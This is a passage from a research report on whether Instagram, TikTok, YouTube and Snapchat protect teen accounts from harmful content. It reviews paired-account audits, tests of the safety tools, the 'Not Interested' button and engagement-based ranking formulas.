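As with posts about despair, these are stronger reasons to allow a video than to recommend it, and a boy can still look up a video that is missing from his feed. But a company that decides which political opinions to keep out of teenagers' feeds has considerable power over what they learn, so the free-expression argument still applies when the rule covers only recommendations.

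### Meta's looser rules

Meta made this argument in January 2025, when it rewrote its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Meta renamed the section "hateful conduct" and dropped a statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion. The new rules let users call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and Meta gives "political and religious discourse" as the reason. Meta kept its bans on slurs and Holocaust denial (Fortune, 2025).

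In *Meta's recent changes to its hateful conduct community standards place marginalised groups*, Sharma (2025) adds that Meta deleted bans on calling women property and Black people farm equipment. Sharma argues that the changes probably breach Meta's duties under the Online Safety Act, but the Act's duties to protect children from harmful content did not take effect until six months later. Since then, a post that Meta's rules allow could still count as hatred from which Meta must protect children in Britain, because the Act's categories don't depend on a company's rules.

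These rules cover users of all ages, so the change also loosened what Instagram allows on teen accounts, except for posts that its separate teen restrictions still exclude. The announcement of the later 13+ setting didn't mention hate, but the setting's limits on strong language may catch some abuse.

It is unclear whether teenagers have seen more hateful posts as a result. Research for Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* began in March 2025, two months after the change. Five young testers used teen accounts for two weeks, and all of them received content that Meta classes as sensitive, according to Accountable Tech's *Instagram Teen Accounts Recommend Body Shaming, Hateful, and Sexual Content* (2025). But the group has no comparable results from before January, so its test can't show whether the new rules increased hateful content. Only Meta's records could now supply a reliable earlier figure,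 because outsiders can no longer test what teen accounts received before the change.

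## Are accounts registered to minors shown less harm than adults' accounts?

Researchers can run a minor's account alongside an adult's and compare what each receives, though they can't do this for last year's feeds. This is the most direct test of a youth policy, because if the policy works, a 13-year-old's account should receive less harmful content than an adult's account that behaves the same way. The researchers' choices about how the accounts behave and what counts as harm apply to both accounts, so they distort the comparison less than they distort a single exposure rate.

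Minors' accounts can be expected to show less harmful content than adults' accounts only where a platform allows the content for adults and withholds it from minors. Content banned for everyone should be equally rare on both. A gap doesn't prove that minors are safe, since half of what an adult receives may still be too much for a child, and children who registered as adults don't get the added protection.

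The published comparisons have conflicting results. In the largest one, TikTok showed less adult-only material to 13-year-olds' accounts than to adults' accounts, but it gave 16-year-olds' accounts little protection and showed minors' accounts no less of the content it bans for everyone.

### TikTok in three countries

Saffari and Pierri made that comparison in their August 2026 audit, using accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. Around New Year, the accounts only scrolled, for five days in each country. On each of five days in April, they scrolled, searched for terms linked to seven kinds of harmful content, and scrolled again. The seven kinds did not include suicide, self-harm or hate speech.

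The accounts collected 36,971 different videos, but the harm rates come from a sample of about 5,200 that a language model labelled. Its labels agreed only moderately with people's (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42). The table shows exposure rates as a share of posts. The two middle columns split the New Year total by how TikTok's rules treat each category.

| Country and stated age | Scrolling, New Year: all harmful | Of which withheld from minors | Of which banned for everyone | Scrolling before search, April | Search results, April |
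|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 13 | 24.5% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 41.5% |
| France, 16 | 23.4% | 16.9% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 49.2% |
| France, 19 | 22.5% | 17.0% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 50.4% |
| France, 40 | 22.6% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 21.8% | 55.6% |
| Italy, 13 | 27.9% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Italy, 16 | 43.0% | 33.3% | 9.7% | 34.4% | 45.7% |
| Italy, 19 | 48.6% | 45.9% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 50.4% |
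| Italy, 40 | 37.2% | 26.7% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 49.2% |
| Sweden, 13 | 23.7% | 8.6% | 15.1% | 12.5% | 36.7% |
| Sweden, 16 | 35.7% | 21.1% | 14.6% | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Sweden, 19 | 38.4% | 27.8% | 10.5% | 23.2% | 34.6% |
| Sweden, 40 | 30.0% | 24.5% | 5.5% | 11.1% | 43.7% |

In the New Year totals, TikTok's age rules appear to make almost no difference in France and to help 13-year-olds moderately in Italy and Sweden. The figures for content that TikTok withholds from minors are more informative. Averaged across the three countries, this content made up about 13% of posts shown to accounts registered as age 13, 24% at 16, 30% at 19 and 22% at 40. The 13-year-olds' accounts received the least, but the 16-year-olds' accounts received slightly more than the 40-year-olds', although TikTok's rule covers everyone under 18.

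Content in the categories that TikTok bans for everyone averaged about 13% for accounts registered as age 13, 10% for age 16, 6% for age 19 and 8% for age 40. If anything, the youngest accounts received the most. The split between banned and withheld content is rough because the software often chose a different category from the human labellers. For example, it sometimes confused dangerous challenges, which are banned, with shocking content, which is withheld. Sexually suggestive videos were the largest category at every age in every country, so these figures mainly measure how TikTok handles sexual content.

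Searching raised the harmful share to between 35% and 56%. In ten of the twelve groups, this was 1.5 to 7.5 times the rate just before the search. The exceptions were the Italian 13- and 16-year-olds' accounts, whose feeds were already 44% and 34% harmful. TikTok showed no visible warning or block. When the accounts went back to scrolling, the harmful share returned to within a few percentage points of where it had started. That is mildly reassuring, but the accounts paused for no more than a second between scrolls. A teenager who searched and then lingered on similar videos would give the recommender system much more information.

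### Three platforms, and more harm at 13

Eltaher and colleagues found that minors' accounts generally received more harmful content than adults'. They compared accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, using two accounts for each combination of platform, age and behaviour. Some accounts scrolled through 300 videos and watched each for about 20 seconds. Others did the same but stopped twice to search, once for everyday subjects and once for riskier ones. People labelled the videos.

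| Platform and behaviour | Harmful share of posts, age 13 | Harmful share of posts, age 18 | Minutes to first harmful video, age 13 | Minutes to first harmful video, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.8% | 5.7% | 3:49 | 8:10 |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.8% | 4.7% | 4:43 | 4:31 |
| YouTube, scrolling only | 15.0% | 8.2% | 3:06 | 3:31 |
| YouTube, with searches | 8.0% | 8.3% | 1:28 | 2:35 |
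| Instagram, scrolling only | 14.2% | 8.2% | 4:02 | 4:12 |

The younger accounts had a higher rate of harmful videos in four of the five comparisons and were shown harmful content sooner in four of the five. The times are weak evidence because they vary widely between accounts. If 8% of videos are harmful and each plays for 20 seconds, the wait for the first harmful video averages about four minutes and typically varies by about as much from one account to the next. With two accounts per group, a difference of 10 or 25 seconds could easily be due to chance.

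Nearly all of the gap in rates between the age-13 and age-18 accounts comes from low-severity videos, such as jokes about sensitive subjects. The accounts received about 24 videos of medium or high severity at age 13 and about 20 at age 18, out of roughly 3,000 at each age. These counts assume a total of 6,000 videos. Eltaher and colleagues give a total of 3,000, but 20 accounts with 300 videos each would make 6,000, and their percentages fit the larger number. The study gives some reason to think that minors' feeds contain more crude or insensitive material, but almost none to think that they contain more serious harm.

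YouTube required parental supervision for the 13-year-olds' accounts, and the researchers chose the least restrictive setting to imitate a child whose parents take little interest. A stricter setting might have changed YouTube's result.

### An earlier experiment on behaviour

A user's behavior can also be a clue to their age. For *#BigTech @Minors* (2025), Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues set up 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok in spring 2023. The profiles behaved like 8-year-olds, 16-year-olds or 16-year-olds who were struggling with their mental health. The researchers also varied the profiles' gender and race, for 12 combinations in all. They reported that the recommendations adapted after a single session. Profiles that behaved like 8-year-olds received almost seven times as much content made for children as those that behaved like 16-year-olds. The struggling 16-year-olds'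 profiles received over 30% more problematic content and over 70% more distressing content than the other 16-year-olds' profiles.

"Problematic" meant unsuitable for children under 13, as it did in *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, which Xue and colleagues based on the same data. The experiment had no adult group, so it can't show whether minors are shown less harm than adults, but it does show why an age comparison has to hold behaviour constant.

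### Why the gap might look small or reversed

A recommender system may start accounts of different ages on different material even when they behave identically, because it can draw on what other users of the same age watch. If dares and crude comedy are more popular among 13-year-olds than among adults, 13-year-olds' accounts could be shown more mildly harmful content even with a working filter. Comparing ages close to 18 reduces this problem. In Saffari and Pierri's New Year data, content meant to be withheld from minors made up 16.9% of posts shown to 16-year-olds' accounts and 17.0% of those shown to 19-year-olds' accounts in France, 33.3% and 45.9% in Italy, and 21.1% and 27.8% in Sweden. A filter that reliably removed such content for under-18s would produce a much larger difference between the two ages.

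TikTok can enforce an age restriction when the content it covers is reliably labelled. European law bans advertising to minors based on profiling, and Solarova and colleagues tested TikTok's compliance with paired accounts on either side of 18. They kept the age gap small so that generational differences in taste wouldn't affect the result. KInIT, the institute that ran the study, reports in *What do children see on TikTok?* that over ten days the adult fitness account received 301 adverts that companies had paid TikTok to show, while the matching minor's account received none. The birth date evidently reached the software that places adverts. But TikTok knows which posts are paid adverts because it sells them, whereas it has to work out which posts are harmful. If the birth date also reaches the filter on ordinary posts, failures there are more likely to come from how content is labelled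 than from the age on the account.

An older test found a difference between minors' and adults' accounts for ordinary posts too. In *Teen Experiences on Social Media*, Edelson compared a 13-year-old's and a 23-year-old's account on TikTok and Instagram Reels. On every account, Edelson watched sexually suggestive videos to the end and scrolled quickly past the rest, then scored the feeds from 0 (not suggestive) to 2 (explicit). TikTok's average was 0.05 for the teenager and 0.54 for the adult, while Instagram's was 1.35 and 1.5. Edelson suspected that TikTok used a different algorithm or a different stock of videos for minors. The results come from one pair of accounts, though Edelson describes them as typical of several tests, and they predate the 2026 audit, which found much higher rates.

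Combining search results with recommendations can make a feed's age rules look weaker than they are, because search results may differ little by age. Edelson's 13-year-old account could find the most suggestive creators on TikTok and Instagram by searching for them directly. In an Italian test of 20 TikTok accounts, Xue and colleagues found that TikTok blocked an English search on the youth accounts but returned results for the Italian equivalent. Software labelled 27.9% of search results harmful for youth accounts and 28.4% for adult accounts. Saffari and Pierri say that searching flattens the age differences, but some remained in their results. The harmful share of search results was 6 to 14 percentage points lower for the 13-year-olds' accounts than for the 40-year-olds', and in France and Italy all three younger accounts had lower rates than any of the older ones.

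Weak labels shrink real differences. If software catches a share *Se* of harmful videos and correctly passes a share *Sp* of harmless ones, and makes these errors equally often at every age, then

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

For Saffari and Pierri's model, the multiplier is 0.52 + 0.87 − 1, or about 0.39, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as a gap of about four. Errors that occur at the same rates in every group can't reverse a gap, but errors that vary between groups can, and there is a sign that they varied. The model wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless videos when the researchers checked it against human labels, yet in April it flagged only about 7% of all videos shown to the Italian 19- and 40-year-olds' accounts.

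Xue and colleagues' results differed depending on whether software or people labelled the videos. Their software found similar rates of harmful videos in both groups' feeds, with a median of 2.3% for youth accounts and 3.4% for adult ones, and they concluded that TikTok may not meaningfully distinguish between ages. But when people labelled 50 videos from each group, they judged 15 of the youth videos and 26 of the adult videos harmful. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40 if the videos were independent, but they weren't, because half of each group's videos came from a single account's searches. Even so, the hand labels suggest that TikTok's protections have some effect that the software did not detect.

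When a study uses too few accounts, chance can produce a gap between minors' and adults' accounts in either direction. Eltaher and colleagues ran two search accounts and two scrolling accounts for 13-year-olds on YouTube. The search accounts behaved exactly like the scrolling accounts until their first search, which came after 100 videos. Of those 100 videos, 7% were harmful, the same share as for the matching adult accounts. For the scrolling accounts, the share was 15% over 300 videos. Accounts with the same stated age and nearly the same behaviour differed by about as much as the 13- and 18-year-olds' accounts did in the study's main result.

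The Italian results are an even clearer warning against relying on a single period. Around New Year, the 13-year-olds' accounts there received less harmful content than the 40-year-olds' (27.9% against 37.2%). In April, in the scrolling before each day's search, they received more (44.2% against 7.5%). The April gap is far too large for the study's margins of error to explain, but those margins don't account for changes from month to month or for any lasting effect of searches on earlier days. The April figures alone would suggest that TikTok was targeting Italian children with harmful videos, while the New Year figures suggest modest protection.

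### A test that would settle it

A decisive test would adapt the paired design that Solarova and colleagues used for advertising:

1. Researchers would create pairs of accounts aged 17 and 19, identical except for a randomly assigned birth date, and run both at the same time. Separate pairs aged 13 and 19 would show whether younger children get more protection.
2. They would also run pairs aged 19 and 21. No youth rule distinguishes these ages, so any gap would show how much feeds differ through chance and taste.
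3. Some pairs would only scroll, while others would linger on one theme, such as dieting or hopelessness. The researchers would analyse search results separately.
4. People who didn't know the account's age would label each video as banned for everyone, withheld from minors, borderline or harmless under the platform's current rules.
5. The team would repeat the test several months later.

The number of accounts matters most. If each account receives 300 videos, and videos in the same feed are as similar as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.05), researchers would need about 36 accounts of each age for every platform and behaviour to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 15% of posts to 10%. The comparisons of minors' and adults' accounts described above used between one and ten. Relying on software labels as weak as those in the 2026 audit would increase the number needed several times over.

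If a platform's filter works, the posts it is supposed to withhold from minors should make up close to none of what 17-year-olds' accounts are shown and a clearly larger share at 19, with no similar jump between 19 and 21. If the share instead rises gradually from 13 to 21, differences in what each age group likes to watch would explain it better than the platform's rules.

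## Do the safety tools built for teenagers work?

Comparing minors' accounts with adults' accounts measures the combined effect of everything a platform does for minors, but researchers can also test advertised protections one at a time. In two large reviews, they judged that more than half of the tools failed. Most of those tools govern messages, comments or time on the app, though, and the reviews provide little evidence of how much harmful content the feed tools keep out. The best evidence that a feed control works comes from tests of TikTok's "Not Interested" button, which sharply reduced unwanted videos when test accounts used it persistently.

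### How to test a tool

The method comes from computer security, where testers act out a situation and see whether a defence responds:

1. They take the company's description of a tool. For example, Meta announced a prompt that would ask Instagram users to reconsider hurtful comments.
2. They create the accounts that the tool should affect, in this case two teen accounts with default settings.
3. They do something that should trigger it, such as posting an insult.
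4. They record whether the tool responds and whether a small change, such as a misspelling, defeats it.

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports that no prompt appeared when testers posted an insult that Meta had used as an example in its own announcement.

It can be difficult to establish what a safety tool is supposed to do because many descriptions are vague. Lexie Matsumoto, who helped test tools on four platforms in 2026, said companies often claim to make something difficult "without ever really describing those measures" (*Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds*, a New York Times article republished by The Star, 2026). Testers then have to interpret the claim, and companies can reply that they never promised what the testers inferred.

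### Instagram's tools in 2025

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook safety director turned whistleblower, began the Instagram review in March 2025. In June and July, he repeated the tests with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research lab that Edelson co-directs. In *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens* (Hendrix, 2025), Béjar said that two advocacy groups, Fairplay and the Molly Rose Foundation, joined because better protection would require regulation. The lab did not write the report's calls for legislation and does not endorse any legislation. The groups had an interest in finding failures, but they recorded their screens throughout, so others can check what happened.

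Meta listed 53 safety measures on its website, and the team tested 47 of them. It rated a tool red if the tool no longer existed or if someone could get around it in under three minutes. Yellow tools gave some protection but had a serious limitation, such as reducing harm without preventing it. Green tools worked as described. The last row before the total is the total minus the first two rows.

| Purpose of the tools | Tested | Green | Yellow | Red |
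|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Limiting sensitive content | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Limiting time on the app, and age checks | 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 8 | 9 | 30 |

Half of the tools therefore had nothing to do with what Instagram recommends. One of the most serious failures involved one of these tools. In March, an adult could start a private chat with a teenager who didn't follow them, four years after Meta said it would prevent this. Meta had fixed the fault by April, but the testers saw no sign that it had deleted or flagged the resulting conversations.

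The eight content tools included limits on sensitive posts in feeds and search, ways for teenagers to reject recommendations, and blocks on certain searches. With the strictest content setting on, the teen accounts still received sexual posts, posts of violent accidents, and content about self-harm and body image. Slight misspellings got around the search blocks, as did Instagram's own search suggestions sometimes. Béjar told Hendrix that after an account reached eating disorder content this way, Instagram also began recommending such content in Reels.

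The red rating is easy to justify for the search blocks but harder for the content filter. Under the scoring rules, a filter that reduced harmful posts without eliminating them should have been rated yellow. To check for a reduction, the team would have needed to count harmful posts with and without the filter, and Fairplay says the review did not measure how often such posts appeared. The review therefore shows that the filter lets harmful posts through, but not whether it reduces their number.

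### Four platforms in 2026

Matsumoto, Béjar, Edelson and two colleagues extended the method to TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube as well as Instagram. They worked at the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of New York University and Northeastern University. The center published the results in June 2026 with the Heat Initiative, the advocacy group behind the Snapchat test described earlier, according to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*.

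The team tested 86 features in three situations: a child using the app normally, a teenager trying to evade a restriction, and an adult trying to reach a child. According to the team's summary, the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, a feature succeeded only if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it. The failure rates by platform come from Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, and the failure counts are calculated from those rates.

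| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| Total | 86 | 51 | 59% |

Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* breaks down the 51 failures. The researchers could not trigger nine features, 34 were broken or very easy to get around, and eight worked but were too hard for a child to find or set up. Excluding those eight, half of the 86 features (43) failed. That figure is a better measure of whether the tools function, though a tool that children can't find won't protect many of them.

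In messages and comments, every feature meant to regulate how users treat each other failed on all four platforms. On Snapchat, adults could find teenagers' accounts and message them. The New York Times reproduced this nearly a month after the researchers told Snap about it. Instagram stopped adults from starting conversations with teenagers who didn't follow them, but the researchers called this protection "compromised" because an adult could reply freely once a teenager wrote first.

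Coverage of the tools that limit content focuses on search. Misspelled search terms got past the restrictions on TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. After a teen account searched for eating disorder and self-harm material on TikTok, the app suggested further searches on the same themes. YouTube's search restrictions passed testing, which suggests that effective restrictions are feasible.

TikTok had removed the harmful search suggestions by late June, when a Times reporter tried a teen account. But after the reporter made a few searches about dieting, the page of suggested content filled with posts celebrating extreme thinness and not eating, according to The Star. One reporter's session isn't enough to estimate how often teenagers see such posts, but it shows that a company can fix the fault researchers report while its recommender system still recommends similar material elsewhere in the app.

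Two of the clearest successes were Instagram's practice of making teenagers' accounts private at sign-up and TikTok's view-only version for users under 13, which has no search or messaging. Unlike the failed search blocks and bullying filters, these protections don't require software to judge what a post or message means, but they do depend on the age that the user gives. In Children and Screens' *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*, Edelson advises using the child's real age on an account, even though the protections are incomplete.

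### What the companies say

Meta said the 2025 review misrepresented its tools. For example, it said it had merged its "Take a Break" reminders into other features rather than abandoning them, according to the BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*. In 2026 it said that some features reported as missing had not been triggered. It said the prompt to reconsider a hurtful comment doesn't appear when the two users follow each other, and that the testers may have seen no warning screens because their feeds contained no sensitive posts.

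These objections to individual ratings are reasonable, but even if the researchers were wrong about all nine missing features, 42 of the 86 would still have failed. Meta's explanation of the comment prompt also reveals a large gap in protection, since many teenagers who bully each other are classmates who follow each other.

Snap said that many of the findings came from deliberate attempts to bypass its protections, and that typical users don't make such attempts. This is a version of the platforms' general objection to test accounts, but it is weak here because teenagers do try to evade restrictions, and an adult who wants to reach children will too. TikTok said an internal review had confirmed that its features worked as intended. It also said that teen accounts have more than 50 of them switched on from the start, but the number of features doesn't show how much they protect anyone.

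YouTube and Meta pointed to parental controls, which the 2026 test left out. They said that children can dismiss ordinary reminders to take a break but not time limits set by a parent. Families that use these controls may therefore get more protection than the failure rates suggest. Other children don't get that benefit, which matters more as companies come to rely on such tools. Researchers at the London School of Economics and the children's rights group 5Rights found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had shifted from protective defaults towards tools that users or parents must operate, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026).

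Meta's most important reply is that teenagers placed in teen accounts have seen less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. This could be true even if both reviews are right, because a filter that a determined teenager can evade in three minutes may still reduce how much sensitive content most teenagers see. But Meta gave no figures for these claims, and outsiders can't calculate them. The reviews also can't show whether Instagram improved between 2025 and 2026. Their failure rates are nearly the same, 64% and 66%, but the first review rated announcements, including some for discontinued tools, and the second used a shorter list and different scoring rules.

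### Five teen accounts over two weeks

Accountable Tech's trial of five Instagram teen accounts, mentioned earlier in connection with hate speech, is more informative about the feed. The testers were aged 18 to 22 and posed as teenagers, one as young as 14. The control account followed only ten of Instagram's most popular accounts. The other four each followed ten popular accounts about health, fitness or dieting and ten about hobbies such as tennis or photography.

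The testers used the accounts for up to an hour a day. They could like, save and comment on posts, but they couldn't search, send messages or follow anyone else. Nobody went looking for harmful material or tried to defeat a filter, so the trial avoids the main weakness of the tool reviews as evidence about feeds.

All five accounts received sexual content, and four received content about body image or disordered eating. But the tester posing as a 17-year-old boy interested in health, football and photography flagged only two posts in two weeks and gave the experience an average score of 4.64 out of 5. The tester posing as a 14-year-old girl who followed weight-loss influencers gave it 2. On another account, which followed popular fitness influencers, the tester reported posts promoting disordered eating by the sixth day.

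The control account received the most sexually explicit content, so an interest in health or dieting can't explain those recommendations. Its tester estimated that about 80% of the feed concerned relationships or crude sexual jokes.

The trial can't give a reliable exposure rate, because the testers logged posts they found "harmful, disturbing, or obscene" without defining those terms and did not count everything they saw. They also knew they were testing Instagram's protections, which may have made them more likely to notice failures. But the accounts began with mainstream influencers, a much more ordinary starting point than months of posts about suicide. As in the larger reviews, the setting that makes teenagers' accounts private worked, according to the Star Tribune.

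### TikTok's Restricted Mode

TikTok promotes an optional setting called Restricted Mode to parents. When the setting is on, the company says it aims to show only content that is "comfortable for all audiences", a stricter standard than its ordinary rules for minors.

People vs Big Tech's *TikTok’s parental controls fail to protect children* describes how campaigners tested TikTok's Restricted Mode in Britain between 29 and 31 May 2026. They registered four accounts as 13-year-olds on factory-reset phones and switched it on before doing anything else. They used two accounts to search for weight-loss content and then eating disorder content, and the other two to search for posts about sadness or depression and then self-harm content.

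The first search on the weight-loss accounts used an ordinary word that many teenagers might type, and the first videos it returned promoted anorexia. The searches about sadness and depression returned videos that referred to suicide. Direct searches for self-harm returned posts that promoted it, including one with instructions, and TikTok suggested a further self-harm search to one account. Three of the accounts were used for only 10 to 15 minutes, and the fourth for just over half an hour.

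The ordinary searches produced the most damaging results, because TikTok can't attribute them to users determined to find forbidden material. People vs Big Tech did not run matching accounts with Restricted Mode off, so the test can't show whether the setting removed anything. The test also covered search results and suggestions, not the For You feed, which might be much cleaner under Restricted Mode. TikTok did not respond to the group's request for comment.

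### Instagram's "13+" setting

The 2025 reviews and trials took place before Meta introduced its "13+" setting that October, so their results don't apply directly to it. Meta says the setting blocks results for a range of search terms, but in the 2026 test, when a child's account began typing a search about eating disorders, Instagram suggested misspelled versions that could get past the restrictions. This finding is about search and doesn't show whether the setting made teenagers' feeds milder.

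The standard itself is also open to doubt. When Meta announced the setting, which it had modelled on the American PG-13 film rating, Béjar told Hendrix that all the eating disorder content Béjar had seen on Instagram would seem to qualify as PG-13. Much of it consisted of people talking about their bodies, unrealistic images and recipes. If Béjar is right, Instagram could apply the standard perfectly and still recommend most of the material that worries eating disorder specialists.

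A film rating also covers a whole film, while Instagram applies its standard to individual posts, so the standard doesn't limit how many permitted posts about body image appear together.

Edelson complained that Meta had announced new rules without giving parents any way to know whether they would work. The paired test described in the previous section would show whether teen accounts receive fewer of the posts Meta promised to hide.

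### Can users correct a feed themselves?

Platforms also give users ways to reject recommendations. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well these work on TikTok for cooking, fitness and sports betting content. They did not describe the accounts as belonging to minors.

To give each account an interest, the researchers first had it search for a topic, watch 25 of the results, then scroll through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Videos on the topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and betting and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, they made up 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for betting and fitness.

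They then copied the viewing history onto new accounts, much as Amnesty International did in France, and made each copy behave differently from then on. In the first comparison, they used two cooking accounts for each behaviour and measured the next 200 videos on each.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos, share of posts | Equivalent in 200 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% | 61 |
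| Skipped them | 16% | 32 |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% | 9 or 10 |

The button reduced cooking videos by 84% compared with continuing to watch, to a level the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish from a feed with no history of interest in cooking. They then repeated the comparison between skipping and using the button five times for each topic. The button worked clearly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no clear difference.

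The effect didn't always last. In the final stage, some accounts went from rejecting the topic to watching it again for 200 videos. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
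| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A user who starts watching cooking videos again probably wants them to return quickly. A quick return of diet videos would be more worrying for a teenager recovering from an eating disorder, who might reject them for weeks and then watch several on one bad evening. The recommender system can't easily distinguish a renewed interest from a lapse. However, Kaplan and colleagues did not test harmful content, for which TikTok may use different rules.

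The experiment probably overstates how much the button helps most users. The software running the test accounts pressed it on every video it recognized as on-topic, while a teenager would first have to find it, either in the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video. But the experiment didn't simulate users taking up new interests. A teenager who rejected diet videos and started watching football might replace the old topic faster.

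Fairplay reported that marking Instagram posts "not interested" did not significantly change the type of content teen accounts received. It gave no counts, and its testers may have used the feature less persistently, so the two results don't show that TikTok's button is better.

Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the controls available on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. Moy found nine common types, which vary widely between platforms, and called them quite limited, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. Moy also noted that little is known about how the controls change a feed or how platforms label content, though labeling affects which posts a control can catch.

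Users can also report harmful posts. According to Fairplay, Meta estimated that fewer than 1% of people who have a harmful experience on Instagram report it, and that only 2% of those who report it get help. That is fewer than two in every 10,000 people who have such an experience. All these controls depend on a teenager recognizing a harmful pattern and wanting it to stop, which may be hardest for those who are already ill.

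## Does ranking for engagement cause the gap?

Recommendation software ranks posts mainly by engagement, meaning measurable behaviour such as watch time, likes, comments and return visits, even when a teenager tries to reject unwanted videos. This explains much of why a feed fills with posts about despair or dieting after a teenager lingers on a few. It doesn't explain why posts that break the rules are still available to recommend, which is a failure of moderation.

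### The ranking formula

The score that decides a post's place in a feed is mainly a weighted sum of predicted actions, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022):

V = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

V is the value of showing this post to this user now. Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take a certain action, such as liking or sharing the post. For watch time, p is the expected number of seconds instead. Each w is a weight that the company sets to reflect how much it values the action, and it can be negative. *Instagram Explore*, a technical blog post, gives a formula for the Explore page that adds points for predicted clicks and likes and subtracts points if the user is likely to ask to see less.

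According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the algorithms essentially predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. Platforms give different weights to each type of engagement. YouTube mainly optimizes for expected watch time. Less is known about TikTok, but it appears to combine likes, comments and play time, and to treat watching a video to the end as a strong signal.

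X has published the weights it uses to rank posts. Social Media Today reports that a predicted like adds 0.5 points, a reply about 5 and a copied link about 20, while a predicted tap on "Not interested" subtracts 43 and a report subtracts 234. A 1-in-468 chance that a user will report a post therefore cancels out a guaranteed like. These penalties protect only users who are likely to object to a post, so they may not protect a teenager absorbed in posts about hopelessness.

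### A worked example

Suppose a platform gives a video 0.1 points for each expected second of watching, 2 for a like and 5 for a share, and subtracts 10 for "Not Interested". These numbers are invented. The platform is choosing between a football video and a video in which someone talks about feeling hopeless, which its rules allow.

| Prediction for this teenager | Football video | Hopelessness video, usually | Hopelessness video, when the teenager is distressed |
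|---|---|---|---|
| Expected watch time | 12 seconds (1.2) | 8 seconds (0.8) | 25 seconds (2.5) |
| Chance of a like | 10% (0.2) | 5% (0.1) | 5% (0.1) |
| Chance of a share | 2% (0.1) | 1% (0.05) | 1% (0.05) |
| Chance of "Not Interested" | 1% (−0.1) | 2% (−0.2) | 2% (−0.2) |
| Score | 1.4 | 0.75 | 2.45 |

The last two columns differ only in watch time. The teenager has been lingering on similar videos, so the software predicts a longer view. This moves the hopelessness video ahead of the football video, which happens whenever the expected watch time exceeds 14.5 seconds. The formula scores a long view the same way whether the viewer is enjoying the video or is upset by it and can't look away.

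The platform could subtract a safety penalty:

V(safe) = V − λh

Here h is the software's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the post is to belong to a theme that may be harmful in quantity, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If h is 0.7 for the hopelessness video and 0 for the football, the football ranks first only when 2.45 − 0.7λ is less than 1.4, which requires λ to be greater than 1.5. If the software is less sure and h is 0.2 for the hopelessness video, λ must exceed 5.25. If the teenager would watch that video for 40 seconds, it scores 3.95 before the penalty, and λ must exceed about 3.6 even when h is 0.7.

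A penalty that works for most users can therefore fail for the teenagers who linger longest, and they may need it most. The company could set λ high enough to cover them too, but that would almost ban posts with this label from the feed, including many recovery stories. It could instead stop counting watch time on these posts, which would cut the hopelessness video's score from 2.45 to −0.05. Neither change affects posts that the software fails to label.

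### Why companies rank this way

Companies rank by engagement because it brings people back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) cites experiments in which users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spent more time on a platform and kept using it for longer than users with unranked feeds. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) adds that several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds long term, and that the differences lasted for months or years.

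Those experiments don't isolate the effect of ranking for engagement, because the ordinary feeds used many other ranking factors and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules on variety. They suggest that abandoning its ranking altogether would hurt a company. A more limited change may do much less harm, and companies have sometimes changed what their ranking rewards. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012, when it switched to watch time because ranking by clicks had encouraged misleading and sexualized thumbnails.

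### The safeguard TikTok withheld

TikTok staff tested how a change to ranking would affect use of the app. The company had said in December 2021 that it was testing this change, a safeguard against clusters of similar, potentially harmful videos. By early 2022, it had introduced the safeguard for 90% of US users and withheld it from the other 10%, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation published on 4 August 2026 and reposted in *The Headline Shook Me*. That 10% would have been about 15 million people at the time.

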